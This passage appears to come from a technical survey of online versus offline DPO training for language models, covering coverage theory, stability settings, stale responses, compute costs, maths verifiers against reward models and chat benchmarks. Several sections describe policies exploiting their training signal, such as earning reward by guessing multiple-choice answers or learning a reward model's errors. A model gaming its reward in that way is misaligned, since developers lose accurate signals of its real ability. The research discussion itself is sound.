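### Why fresh responses help

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage of fresh responses in terms of coverage, which roughly means how often a policy's responses differ in the ways that distinguish good responses from bad ones.

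Suppose the best policy for some prompts would include a worked example in half of its responses, but the starting policy does so in only 1%. A preference pair is informative about worked examples only if exactly one of its two responses includes one, which is true of about 2% of pairs from the starting policy. If the first round of training raises the share of responses with a worked example to 10%, then 18% of the next pairs will be informative. With offline DPO, the share of informative pairs stays at about 2% however long training lasts, because all the pairs come from the starting policy.

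The formal version describes each response by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ and considers policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ is the covariance of the features when $\pi$ writes the responses, the coverage of the target $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\, \mathbb{V}(\pi)$. In other words, no combination of features varies more than $C$ times as much under the target as under $\pi$. A low $C$ is good. In the example, $C$ falls from about 25 to about 2.8 after the first round.

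#### The theorem and its assumptions

Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward, that the target policy has the form above, that its responses vary in every feature, and that coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, and training finds the policy that minimises the DPO loss on that batch. The reference model is always $\pi_0$.

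Their main theorem is that, with high probability, the policy's distance from the target shrinks by at least a constant factor every round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size, provided the batch is large enough for the starting coverage. A policy closer to the target generates more informative pairs, which make the next estimate more accurate. The result requires no special exploration.

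For comparison, they prove a worst-case lower bound for any method that learns only from comparisons of the starting policy's responses. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{online}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the starting policy and $C$ is now the worst coverage within that distance. Poor coverage multiplies the whole cost of precision offline, but only a logarithm online. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give a million pairs offline and about 39,000 online. These numbers leave out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, so they show how the costs grow and should not be used to plan a dataset.

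#### What the theory predicts

Offline training should stall while online training keeps improving. Kim and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a Pythia policy of about 1.4 billion parameters and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off after one pass and then got worse. They averaged five runs of each, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seed.

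The theory also favours large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones in between. This holds only if coverage worsens fast enough with distance from the target. The paper's experiments kept the batch size fixed, so they did not test this schedule.

The theorem assumes that each round fits a whole batch before sampling again, so it describes semi-online training better than fully online training ($s = 1$). This makes the small difference between semi-online and online DPO at Meta less surprising. But the theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the features are fixed. Always labelling the higher-scoring response as chosen violates the first assumption, and using a large neural network violates the second. Training converges quickly on the preferences of whatever labels the data, so if the reward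 model is wrong, the policy learns its errors too.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also derives a guarantee for online DPO without added exploration. It bounds regret, the total reward lost by not using the best policy from the start.

Refreshing only the rejected response in each pair loses much of the benefit of online DPO. Pan and colleagues analyse this case, where the chosen responses stay fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy. They prove that the gradient is close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The quality of the chosen responses then limits how good the policy can become.

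### Why offline DPO gained so little in WildReward

Offline DPO barely improved the policy in Peng and colleagues' experiments but gave large gains at Meta. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the reward model, either for three passes offline or for three rounds online. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Study | Start | Offline | Online | Offline gain as a share of online gain |
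|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 33.1 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 9% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, GPT-4o judge | 32.0 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 24% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, GPT-4-1106 judge | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | 32.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 69% |

Online DPO won every time, but offline DPO's share of the gain ranged from almost nothing to more than two-thirds. Peng and colleagues and the Meta team started from the same policy, so the starting model cannot explain the difference between them. Several other things differed:

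- The reward model was WildReward in one study and Athene-RM-8B in the other.
- Peng and colleagues used 20,000 prompts, 40% of them maths or commonsense reasoning. The Meta team used 1,000 chat prompts.
- The Meta runs lasted up to 1,500 updates. One pass through Peng and colleagues' prompts takes about 313, and they do not report the number of passes.
- The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for Peng and colleagues and $10^{-6}$ at Meta. The Meta chat runs used a $\beta$ of 0.01, while Peng and colleagues do not report theirs.
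- The Meta team selected the best checkpoint with the reward model. Peng and colleagues do not describe any selection.
- Peng and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt offline and eight online.
- The judge was gpt-4o-mini in one study, and GPT-4-1106 or GPT-4o in the other.

Neither team isolated any of these. Changing only the judge moved offline DPO's share from 24% to 46% in Meta's experiments, so the choice of judge could account for a good part of the spread. A low learning rate does not fully explain WildReward's result, because Kim and colleagues used a lower one, $3 \times 10^{-7}$, and still gained nine points offline. A developer with an existing offline run can't tell from these studies how much online training would add, but can find out with little extra compute by refreshing the responses once and training for another round.

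### Online DPO against GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues describe online DPO as slightly ahead of GRPO. In chat, online DPO led by 4 to 8 points on both AlpacaEval columns and on Arena-Hard with GPT-4-1106 as judge, but GRPO led by 4 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge. The intervals do not overlap in any of these comparisons. However, each method was run only once and the ranking depends on the judge, so the results do not establish that either method is better for chat.

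The maths results are close for a more basic reason. In the online maths runs, the team updated the reference model together with the copy that writes responses. At $s = 1$, this makes the policy and the reference model identical every time the program computes the loss. Every update is then like the first one of an ordinary run, with a margin of zero, and the gradient for a pair is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

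If GRPO trains on the same two responses, with a reward of 1 for the correct one and 0 for the incorrect one, the average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Apart from GRPO's small KL penalty, the gradient is the one above without the factor $\beta$. The methods differ when the group is larger, because GRPO trains on all the responses and gives a rare correct answer more weight. Increasing GRPO's group from 4 to 8 responses raised MATH-500 accuracy from 55.7% to 58.1%, and a group of 12 gave 57.6%.

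The two methods were less alike in chat because the reference model stayed fixed and the reward model's scores varied in size. Only GRPO uses the size of those scores.

### Settings that keep training stable

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged suddenly. The settings they used for online DPO differed by task.

| Setting | Maths | Chat | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
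| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Adam epsilon | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reference model refreshed | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum length (tokens) | 2,048 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Prompts per update | 64 | 32 | 32 |

The last column covers runs that mixed maths and chat prompts, which the team tried because training on either kind alone transferred poorly to the other. The GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001. This coefficient isn't comparable with DPO's $\beta$, because the effect of GRPO's penalty depends on the size of the rewards.

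For a new chat run, $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 and a learning rate between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ are within the range that worked in these studies. Kim and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for chat and 0.1 for summaries, both with 128 pairs per update. The learning rate and $\beta$ should be changed one at a time, since each affects how far the policy moves from the reference model.

#### Refreshing the reference model

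In maths, training was more likely to collapse when the reference model was kept fixed. In a collapse, the policy's responses became very short and its reward on held-out problems fell. Faster training also raised the risk. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so training on the preference pairs could make it briefer rather than more accurate. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that the split between very short and very long responses contributed to the collapse. In stable runs, responses gradually grew longer.

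Kim and colleagues advise against refreshing the reference model. If every round reached its exact optimum, $K$ rounds with a refreshed reference would produce

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference with $\beta$ divided by $K$. Ten refreshes at $\beta = 0.1$ would thus have the same target as $\beta = 0.01$ without any. As $K$ grows, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

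Their evidence comes from REBEL, a related method that fits differences between reward scores and refreshes its reference model every round. REBEL's length-controlled win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. The fall is in the predicted direction but too small to be convincing.

The source of the reward helps reconcile the two positions. Putting nearly all the probability on high-reward answers is close to the goal when a verifier checks that they are correct, but with a learned reward model it also reinforces whatever the reward model overrates. Keeping the reference fixed is therefore the safer default for chat, and the Meta team did this in its chat runs.

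#### Adam epsilon and clipping

Adam, the usual algorithm for updating the weights, changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division makes the step nearly independent of the gradient's size unless the gradient is small compared with $\epsilon$.

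If a weight has a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, Adam with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ moves it by 99% of the learning rate, almost as far as it would for a gradient a thousand times larger. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, Adam moves it by only about 1% of the learning rate. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger epsilon reduced the sudden failures, and they suggest that a small one turns near-zero gradients into noisy full-sized steps. A larger epsilon also slows learning, so they suggest raising the learning rate or the clipping limit to compensate.

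$\beta$ multiplies the DPO gradient, so it also affects how strongly $\epsilon$ acts. Near the start of training, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the gradients ten times smaller, so the same $\epsilon$ suppresses the updates more. A developer who uses the maths runs' $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ for a chat run with $\beta = 0.01$ could find that the policy barely changes.

Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its size exceeds a limit, which reduces the effect of an unusual batch. The chat runs kept epsilon at $10^{-8}$ but set this limit to 0.1, a tenth of the limit used in the maths runs.

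#### Entropy

The entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely the policy spreads probability across possible tokens. With two possible tokens, it is 0.50 if their probabilities are 80% and 20%, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%. As entropy falls, the responses to a prompt become more alike, so the program has fewer real differences to form pairs from.

In maths, entropy fell sharply under semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO, even though the average response length stayed stable. It did not appear to fall under offline DPO, but Lanchantin and colleagues may have missed a fall because they measured entropy on the sampled responses, which the trained policy does not write in offline DPO. Entropy fell less in the chat runs, which the team attributes to the task or to the reward model's finer scores.

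They tried adding a term to the loss that rewards higher entropy, with weights from 0.0001 to 0.0005, but did not find a reliable way to keep entropy stable. Tracking entropy is still worthwhile because the change was not visible from response length alone. A developer can also count duplicate responses and, when using a verifier, prompts that yield no preference pair.

#### Changes that made no difference

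The Meta team tested several additions to the loss in maths, with no clear benefit.

Earlier work on iterative DPO had found it helpful to add a term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response. The term is meant to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely during training, a weakness that Lambert describes. In these runs, the chosen responses' probabilities did not fall much, so the term had little to correct. Dividing it by response length favoured short responses, and length normalisation also made GRPO less stable.

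Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one also made no difference. This all-pairs loss has the same average gradient as picking one such pair at random, so it could only reduce noise, and noise was apparently not limiting training. Adding the GRPO loss to the all-pairs loss, with a weight of 0.01 or 0.001, left reward and entropy about the same.

### How stale responses affect each method

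A developer can save time by training on responses from slightly older weights. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, used the Reddit summaries to test how well several methods tolerate this. They generated $N$ batches of responses with the policy and then trained it on them one after another, so $N$ corresponds to the refresh interval $s$. They treated the scores from a separate "gold" reward model of 6.7 billion parameters as the true quality.

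PPO did best at $N = 1$, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as $N$ grew. Online DPO kept most of its performance and was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. It also used two responses per prompt, while the others used one. To test whether the extra response explained the difference, the team sampled two responses and ran supervised fine-tuning on the better one. This also failed with old responses, so DPO's robustness seems to come from comparing the responses in each pair. Larger policies were more robust to old responses, but larger reward models made no difference.

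Policy-gradient methods have trouble with old responses because their gradient estimate is valid only for text sampled from the current policy. The usual correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so small changes compound over a long response. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 145. In a batch of 64 where the other responses have a weight of 1, that response would dominate, and the batch would carry about as much information as two equally weighted responses.

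*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) identifies these extreme weights as the cause of unstable training with GRPO and similar methods. In *GAC* (2026), GRPO lost accuracy on reasoning tasks when the responses were 16 updates old, and collapsed when they were 32 updates old. The DPO loss needs no importance weights, because it is a valid classification loss for any pair, whoever wrote the responses. Old pairs still become less informative, as the coverage argument explains, but they do not make the gradient explode through extreme weights.

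This advantage over GRPO may not last. Huang and colleagues kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old by lowering the learning rate when a few weights dominated. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method in *GAC* scored 53.7% with old responses, while ordinary GRPO scored 53.8% with fresh ones. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports that a different loss, designed for old responses, was faster and performed better than online DPO. These studies used different tasks and models from Noukhovitch and colleagues, so they do not measure how much more delay DPO tolerates than GRPO.

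### Compute and asynchronous sampling

Online DPO needs less compute than GRPO for the same number of sampled responses. As a rough rule, training on a token takes three times the arithmetic of generating or reading it. Consider a policy that generates eight responses per prompt, with reward and reference models of the same size as the policy. If generating one response takes 1 unit of compute, GRPO needs 8 units for generation, 8 for scoring, 8 for the reference model and 24 for training, or 48 in total. Online DPO trains on only two of the responses, so the same steps take 8, 8, 2 and 6 units, or 24 in total. It saves less than half the time, because generation uses GPUs inefficiently and both methods generate the same amount of text.

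The Meta team used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for inference. A longer refresh interval lets more machines generate at once and requires fewer transfers of new weights to the generating GPUs.

These transfers can take a lot of time. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites queries for a video search service and trains through tens of thousands of updates a week. At four seconds each, 20,000 transfers of the weights would take about 22 hours. For this reason, and because GRPO trains on every sampled response, the developers chose a semi-online preference method, which reuses one set of pairs for many updates before sampling again. They say their experience agrees with earlier findings that semi-online training closes most of the gap, but this is not a controlled comparison.

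Asynchronous sampling runs generation and training at the same time. While some GPUs train on one batch, others generate the next with the previous weights, so each response comes from a policy that is one update old. If generation takes 40 seconds and an update takes 20, alternating them takes 60 seconds per update and overlapping them takes 40. The gain is largest when the two take equally long, because otherwise some GPUs sit idle.

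Noukhovitch and colleagues found that online DPO with this delay matched the quality of ordinary online DPO for policies of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the largest policy trained 25% faster. In a chat run with Llama 3.1 8B, the delay cut training time by about 40%, and GPT-4 judged the quality equal. Part of the speed-up came from software, at least in the smaller runs. The asynchronous version generated text with vLLM, a library built for generation, while the ordinary version used a general training library that was about 12 times slower at generation in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The gain should be smaller for a team that already generates with vLLM.

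If generation is the bottleneck, the trainer can make two or three updates on each batch instead of one. For the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter policies, this produced higher win rates from the same number of responses. However, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that such attempts to save more compute reduced performance. A delay of one update is therefore easier to accept, and a developer can lengthen it while checking that quality on held-out prompts does not fall.

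## Mathematical reasoning

Many maths problems have a known answer, so a verifier can check the policy's solutions without a reward model. Reward models are still common in maths training, because a program cannot check every kind of answer and a developer who also trains on chat prompts needs a reward model anyway. But training on a reward model's scores can make the policy worse at maths, as it did in one of Meta's runs.

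### How a wrong solution gets the top score

Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2.5 hours. One response is "180 / 2.5 = 72 km/h". Another defines the variables, states the formula and sets out each step, but incorrectly arrives at 75 km/h. A scalar reward model scores each response in a single pass and may not check the division. Well-presented solutions were often correct in its training comparisons, so it may give the second response the higher score. The DPO update then makes that incorrect response more likely.

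Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of mistake happens in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They had three language models each solve the same 250 problems, many with answers in awkward formats. They then compared several rule-based checkers, a language model trained to check answers, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths. They counted a solution as accepted by the reward model if its score reached a threshold.

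| Checker | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rules) | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library (rules) | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| math_verify in the verl training software (rules) | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| general-verifier (language model) | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

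The rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong solution, but they reject many correct ones. The reward model errs in the opposite direction, accepting nearly a fifth of the wrong solutions even with the strictest threshold.

Online DPO uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, not a threshold. Interpolating between the results at the four thresholds tested suggests that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one about 80% of the time, although these solutions are to different problems and the rate within one problem may differ. At this rate, the reward model's labels are least reliable on hard problems, which the policy most needs to learn. If only one response in eight is correct, and the scores of correct and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, a wrong response gets the highest score in about 55% of groups, compared with about 11%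 if four of the eight are correct.

### Pairs from a verifier

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta instructed the policy to end every maths solution with its answer in a fixed format, so that a program could extract it. Their verifier, the Math-Verify library, treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Each preference pair consists of a randomly chosen correct solution and a randomly chosen incorrect one. They excluded proofs because matching answers cannot check them, and multiple-choice questions because a policy can earn the reward by guessing.

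*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of check as "simple but brittle", since a correct answer in an unexpected format fails it. About half of the solutions were correct, so the table implies that roughly a quarter of those the best rule-based checker marked wrong were right, as were almost half of those the strictest checker marked wrong. In online DPO, these solutions can become rejected responses. If both responses in a pair are correct, training on that pair mostly teaches the policy which notation the checker accepts.

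A language model can instead compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, which a reward model does not have. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested 13 language models and Math-Verify as verifiers on 168 cases, and gpt-oss-120b reached 95% agreement. The choice of verifier made little difference to the trained policy when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

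Verifiers also produce no pair when all the solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that eight responses include both kinds is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

If each sampled solution is correct with probability $p$, the chance that eight samples include both a correct and an incorrect solution is 99% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.05$ and 8% at $p = 0.01$. A verifier can only produce a preference pair when both are present, so the hardest problems rarely contribute to training. A reward model would still rank eight wrong solutions, which is the main argument for using one alongside a verifier.

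### Training on chat, maths or both

Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether online DPO on chat tasks improves performance on maths tasks, and vice versa. Their chat runs used WildChat prompts and the reward model Athene-RM-8B, and their maths runs used competition problems and the verifier. They also trained on the two kinds of task one after the other, and on both together. In the combined runs, they labelled the maths pairs with the verifier and the chat pairs with the reward model. GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks. AMC23 is a small set of problems from a 2023 American school competition. All figures are percentages.

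| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| For comparison: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, no further training | 67.2 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 56.4 |

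Chat training lowered the policy's MATH-500 score by 12 points, about a quarter of its previous score. The standard errors on that test are below two points, so the drop is real. AMC23 shows the same pattern, but less certainly, because its standard errors are four to six points.

The order of training strongly affects maths accuracy. Maths training after chat training brought MATH-500 back up to 54.7, whereas chat training after maths training lowered it from 58.7 to 33.3, below the untrained policy's score. The score fell this far even though the team chose the checkpoint for these runs by averaging the chat and maths rewards on held-out prompts.

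Training on maths and chat together kept nearly all of the maths gain. The mixed run scored 57.3 on MATH-500, which is within the error of the maths-only result, and its chat scores were slightly above those of chat training alone. Training on chat first and maths second gave clearly better chat scores than the mixed run and a MATH-500 score only 2.6 points lower, so the mixed run is not the best choice for every purpose.

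Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that maths training helps on chat benchmarks because these include maths and coding questions. The chat-then-maths run is the best evidence, since its second stage added only maths problems and still raised AlpacaEval by nine points and Arena-Hard by twelve. The score of 78.8 for maths followed by chat is much weaker evidence, because that run used 100,000 chat prompts and could last for 15,000 updates, while the chat-only run used 1,000 prompts and could last for 1,500 updates.

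The study does not establish why chat training reduced maths performance. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the decline in the maths-then-chat run to the policy optimising for the reward model's score, but they do not describe the failed solutions. Some may have been correct but lacked the fixed ending that the verifier requires. Reading fifty of them would show whether the policy had lost its ability to reason or had only stopped formatting its answers correctly.

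### Why WildReward did not hurt maths

Peng and colleagues started from the same Llama model and used only learned scores, yet their policy gained four points on GSM8K and two on MATH-500. There are several possible reasons why they didn't see the drop that Meta saw.

A better reward model is the least convincing of these explanations. On RM-Bench Hard, Athene-RM-8B ranked 51.4% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing, but ArmoRM was only slightly better, and Peng and colleagues' run with ArmoRM left MATH-500 almost unchanged. Athene was more accurate than ArmoRM on RM-Bench's medium-difficulty pairs (76.6% to 71.5%) and slightly better at picking correct answers in PPE (62.0% to 60.6%). The reward model may account for the two-point difference between the WildReward and ArmoRM policies, but it is unlikely to account for a loss of twelve points.

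The amount of training differed much more. Meta's full chat run had twice the learning rate and nearly five times as many updates as one pass through Peng and colleagues' prompts. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each update, so a weight could move nearly ten times as far in the Meta run. The true ratio could be smaller, because the WildReward run may have made several passes and the Meta team may have selected an early checkpoint. The chat results fit this explanation, though. The AlpacaEval score rose by 31 points in the Meta run but by only eight in the WildReward run, which also lost less in maths.

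The prompts also differed. A fifth of Peng and colleagues' prompts were maths problems, so an average update included about 13 maths pairs out of 64. The Meta chat run used a random sample of opening messages to ChatGPT, with no maths problems deliberately added. Labels that are right only somewhat more often than wrong could still stop the policy's maths from getting worse.

The prompts and the amount of training are therefore the more likely causes, but neither study varied them separately. Repeating the WildReward run without its maths prompts would show how much those prompts contributed.

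### Larger reward models and maths prompts

Some of the best evidence on these causes comes from older work on PPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model that scored 46% on GSM8K, and changed one part of the training at a time. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the policy reached 53%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data raised this to 58%, but the average over all the paper's tests rose only from 62.2% to 62.8%. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that larger reward models improve maths by up to five points and other skills very little.

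The five-point gain is somewhat uncertain. All the GSM8K scores in the study's tables are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test of about 200 problems, so the gain would amount to about ten problems. The larger reward model also lost most of its advantage when the team trained both sizes on a broader mix of data that included labelled maths solutions, with the policies then scoring 51.0% and 51.5%.

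Prompts had a larger effect, but only with a strong reward model. The best policy, trained with prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, reached 62%, a gain of 16 points. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback prompts. Adding maths prompts may therefore not help unless the reward model can judge the answers. When Ivison and colleagues mixed maths and coding prompts into a larger general set, maths scores did not consistently improve.

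They also found that longer training kept improving AlpacaEval scores while GSM8K scores fell. Meta's chat run also got better at chat and worse at maths, which strengthens the case that too much training on a learned reward model's scores contributed to its decline in maths.

### Using both signals on one problem

Tao and colleagues combined the verifier and the reward model so that each could make up for the other's weakness. Their method, HERO, first divides the solutions to a problem into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores to a value $u$ between 0 and 1. The reward is then

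$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 + b\,(2u - 1) & \text{if the verifier accepts the solution,}\\ a\,(2u - 1) & \text{if it rejects the solution,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small numbers such as 0.05. Suppose that two correct solutions score 3 and 1, and two wrong ones score 5 and 0. The reward model alone would rank the wrong solution with a score of 5 first. HERO gives the correct solutions 1.05 and 0.95 and the wrong ones 0.05 and −0.05, so the reward model can change the order only within each group. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

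After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B-Base, the team used GRPO to train the model on 2,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers and on two that needed a language model to judge the answers.

| Training problems | Signal | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model | 56.4% | 54.6% |
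| Easy to check | Verifier | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | Both | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Verifier | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Hard to check | Both | 56.8% | 56.5% |

A learned score alone raised maths accuracy by seven to eight points here, so learned rewards do not always harm maths. Unlike in Meta's chat run, the reward model was a maths specialist and every training prompt was a maths problem. The verifier did better when training used problems it could check, but training on problems it could not check left the policy slightly below its starting point on the easily checked tests.

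Combining the signals gave the best result every time with the first starting model, and on average with a second, weaker one. With the weaker model, however, the verifier alone was no better than the reward model alone on the easily checked tests. When used with the verifier, a reward model ten times larger added less than a point on those tests, so the extra size that seemed to help Ivison and colleagues may matter less when a program checks the answers.

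These runs used GRPO. When online DPO pairs the highest-reward solution with the lowest, only the order of the rewards matters, so the formula reduces to sorting the solutions by the verifier's verdict and then by the reward model's score. In the example, the correct solution with a score of 3 becomes the chosen response, and the wrong solution with a score of 0 becomes the rejected response.

A developer could instead reject the wrong solution with the highest score. In the example, this is the solution with a score of 5, so training would directly discourage the fluent mistake. However, a correct solution in an unusual format also tends to score highly, so if the verifier mistakenly marks it wrong, this rule may select it for rejection.

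DPO needs more care when none of the sampled solutions to a problem is correct. HERO keeps the reward differences between wrong solutions small, but DPO gives a pair of wrong solutions the same starting weight as any other pair. A developer who wants to use such pairs should reduce their weight or include only a few.

### Scoring the steps

A verifier that checks only the final answer treats a solution as entirely right or entirely wrong. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, DPO lowers the probability of the whole text, including the six correct steps. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) cites this as the reason for Step-DPO, an earlier method that trains only on the first incorrect step.

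Step-level training compares two versions of the next step after the same opening. With $s_1, \dots, s_{l-1}$ as the steps so far, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_c \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_c \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_r \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_r \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{l-1})}\right)\right],$$

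where $s_c$ is the best candidate for step $l$ and $s_r$ the worst. This is the ordinary DPO loss with the earlier steps treated as part of the prompt. Existing DPO software can therefore run it unchanged, and the difficulty lies in finding out which steps are good.

Labels can come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole solution. *Full-Step-DPO* uses a process reward model to reward every step, so training does not depend only on the first error.

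*MARGE* (2025) estimates how promising each intermediate point of a solution is without using a learned step score. The policy continues from each point several times, and the estimate is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. One correct and one incorrect continuation form a DPO pair, and the method drops points where the estimated share is very high or very low. The labels are based on checked answers, but sampling takes a lot of compute. Four continuations from each point of a ten-step solution take about as much text as 20 complete solutions.

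*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) also samples new pairs from the current policy in every iteration. It separates a short description of each step from the detailed working and trains on preference pairs for both. To get step-level labels more efficiently, it uses twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that focuses computation on promising partial solutions.

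Step-level labels are most useful for long solutions, where one early mistake can invalidate a lot of otherwise correct work. For short word problems, verifier pairs are a better starting point because they are simpler, and a process reward model can also score a fluent but wrong step above a correct one.

### Choosing the signal

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can check.

- If the answers are known and are numbers or simple expressions, use a rule-based verifier. Read about a hundred of the solutions it turns down before training, and change the checker if many of them are correct.
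- If the answers are known but take complicated forms, use a language model that compares each answer with the reference.
- If there is no reference answer, as with most proofs and explanations, use a reward model that has ranked the policy's own maths solutions accurately in a trial. Keep a separate set of problems with known answers, and stop training if accuracy on them falls.
- If the policy must also improve at chat, train on both kinds of prompt together, with the verifier labelling the maths pairs and the reward model the chat pairs. If the two have to run in stages, put maths last.
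- If the verifier leaves too many problems without a pair, add the reward model to rank solutions within the correct and incorrect groups. The support for this comes from GRPO, so compare it with a verifier-only run before relying on it in online DPO.

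## Instruction following and open-ended chat

Researchers use "instruction following" for two skills. One is obeying explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, which a program can check. The other is answering a request in a way that people or a judge prefer. Training can make a model's answers more preferred but worse at meeting constraints, because a detailed, well-organised answer can win a comparison even if it ignores the word limit.

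### What the benchmarks measure

IFEval, the older test of checkable constraints, has 541 prompts covering 25 types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints. They built IFBench to test models on unfamiliar ones, such as including three numbers in the 22nd sentence. They concede that such constraints can seem contrived, and that many constraints from real users are hard to check.

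AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure what a judge prefers. *WildBench* (2024) does the same with 1,024 harder tasks from real users. For each task, the judge uses a manually checked rubric to compare the response with one from GPT-4. Scores run from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better).

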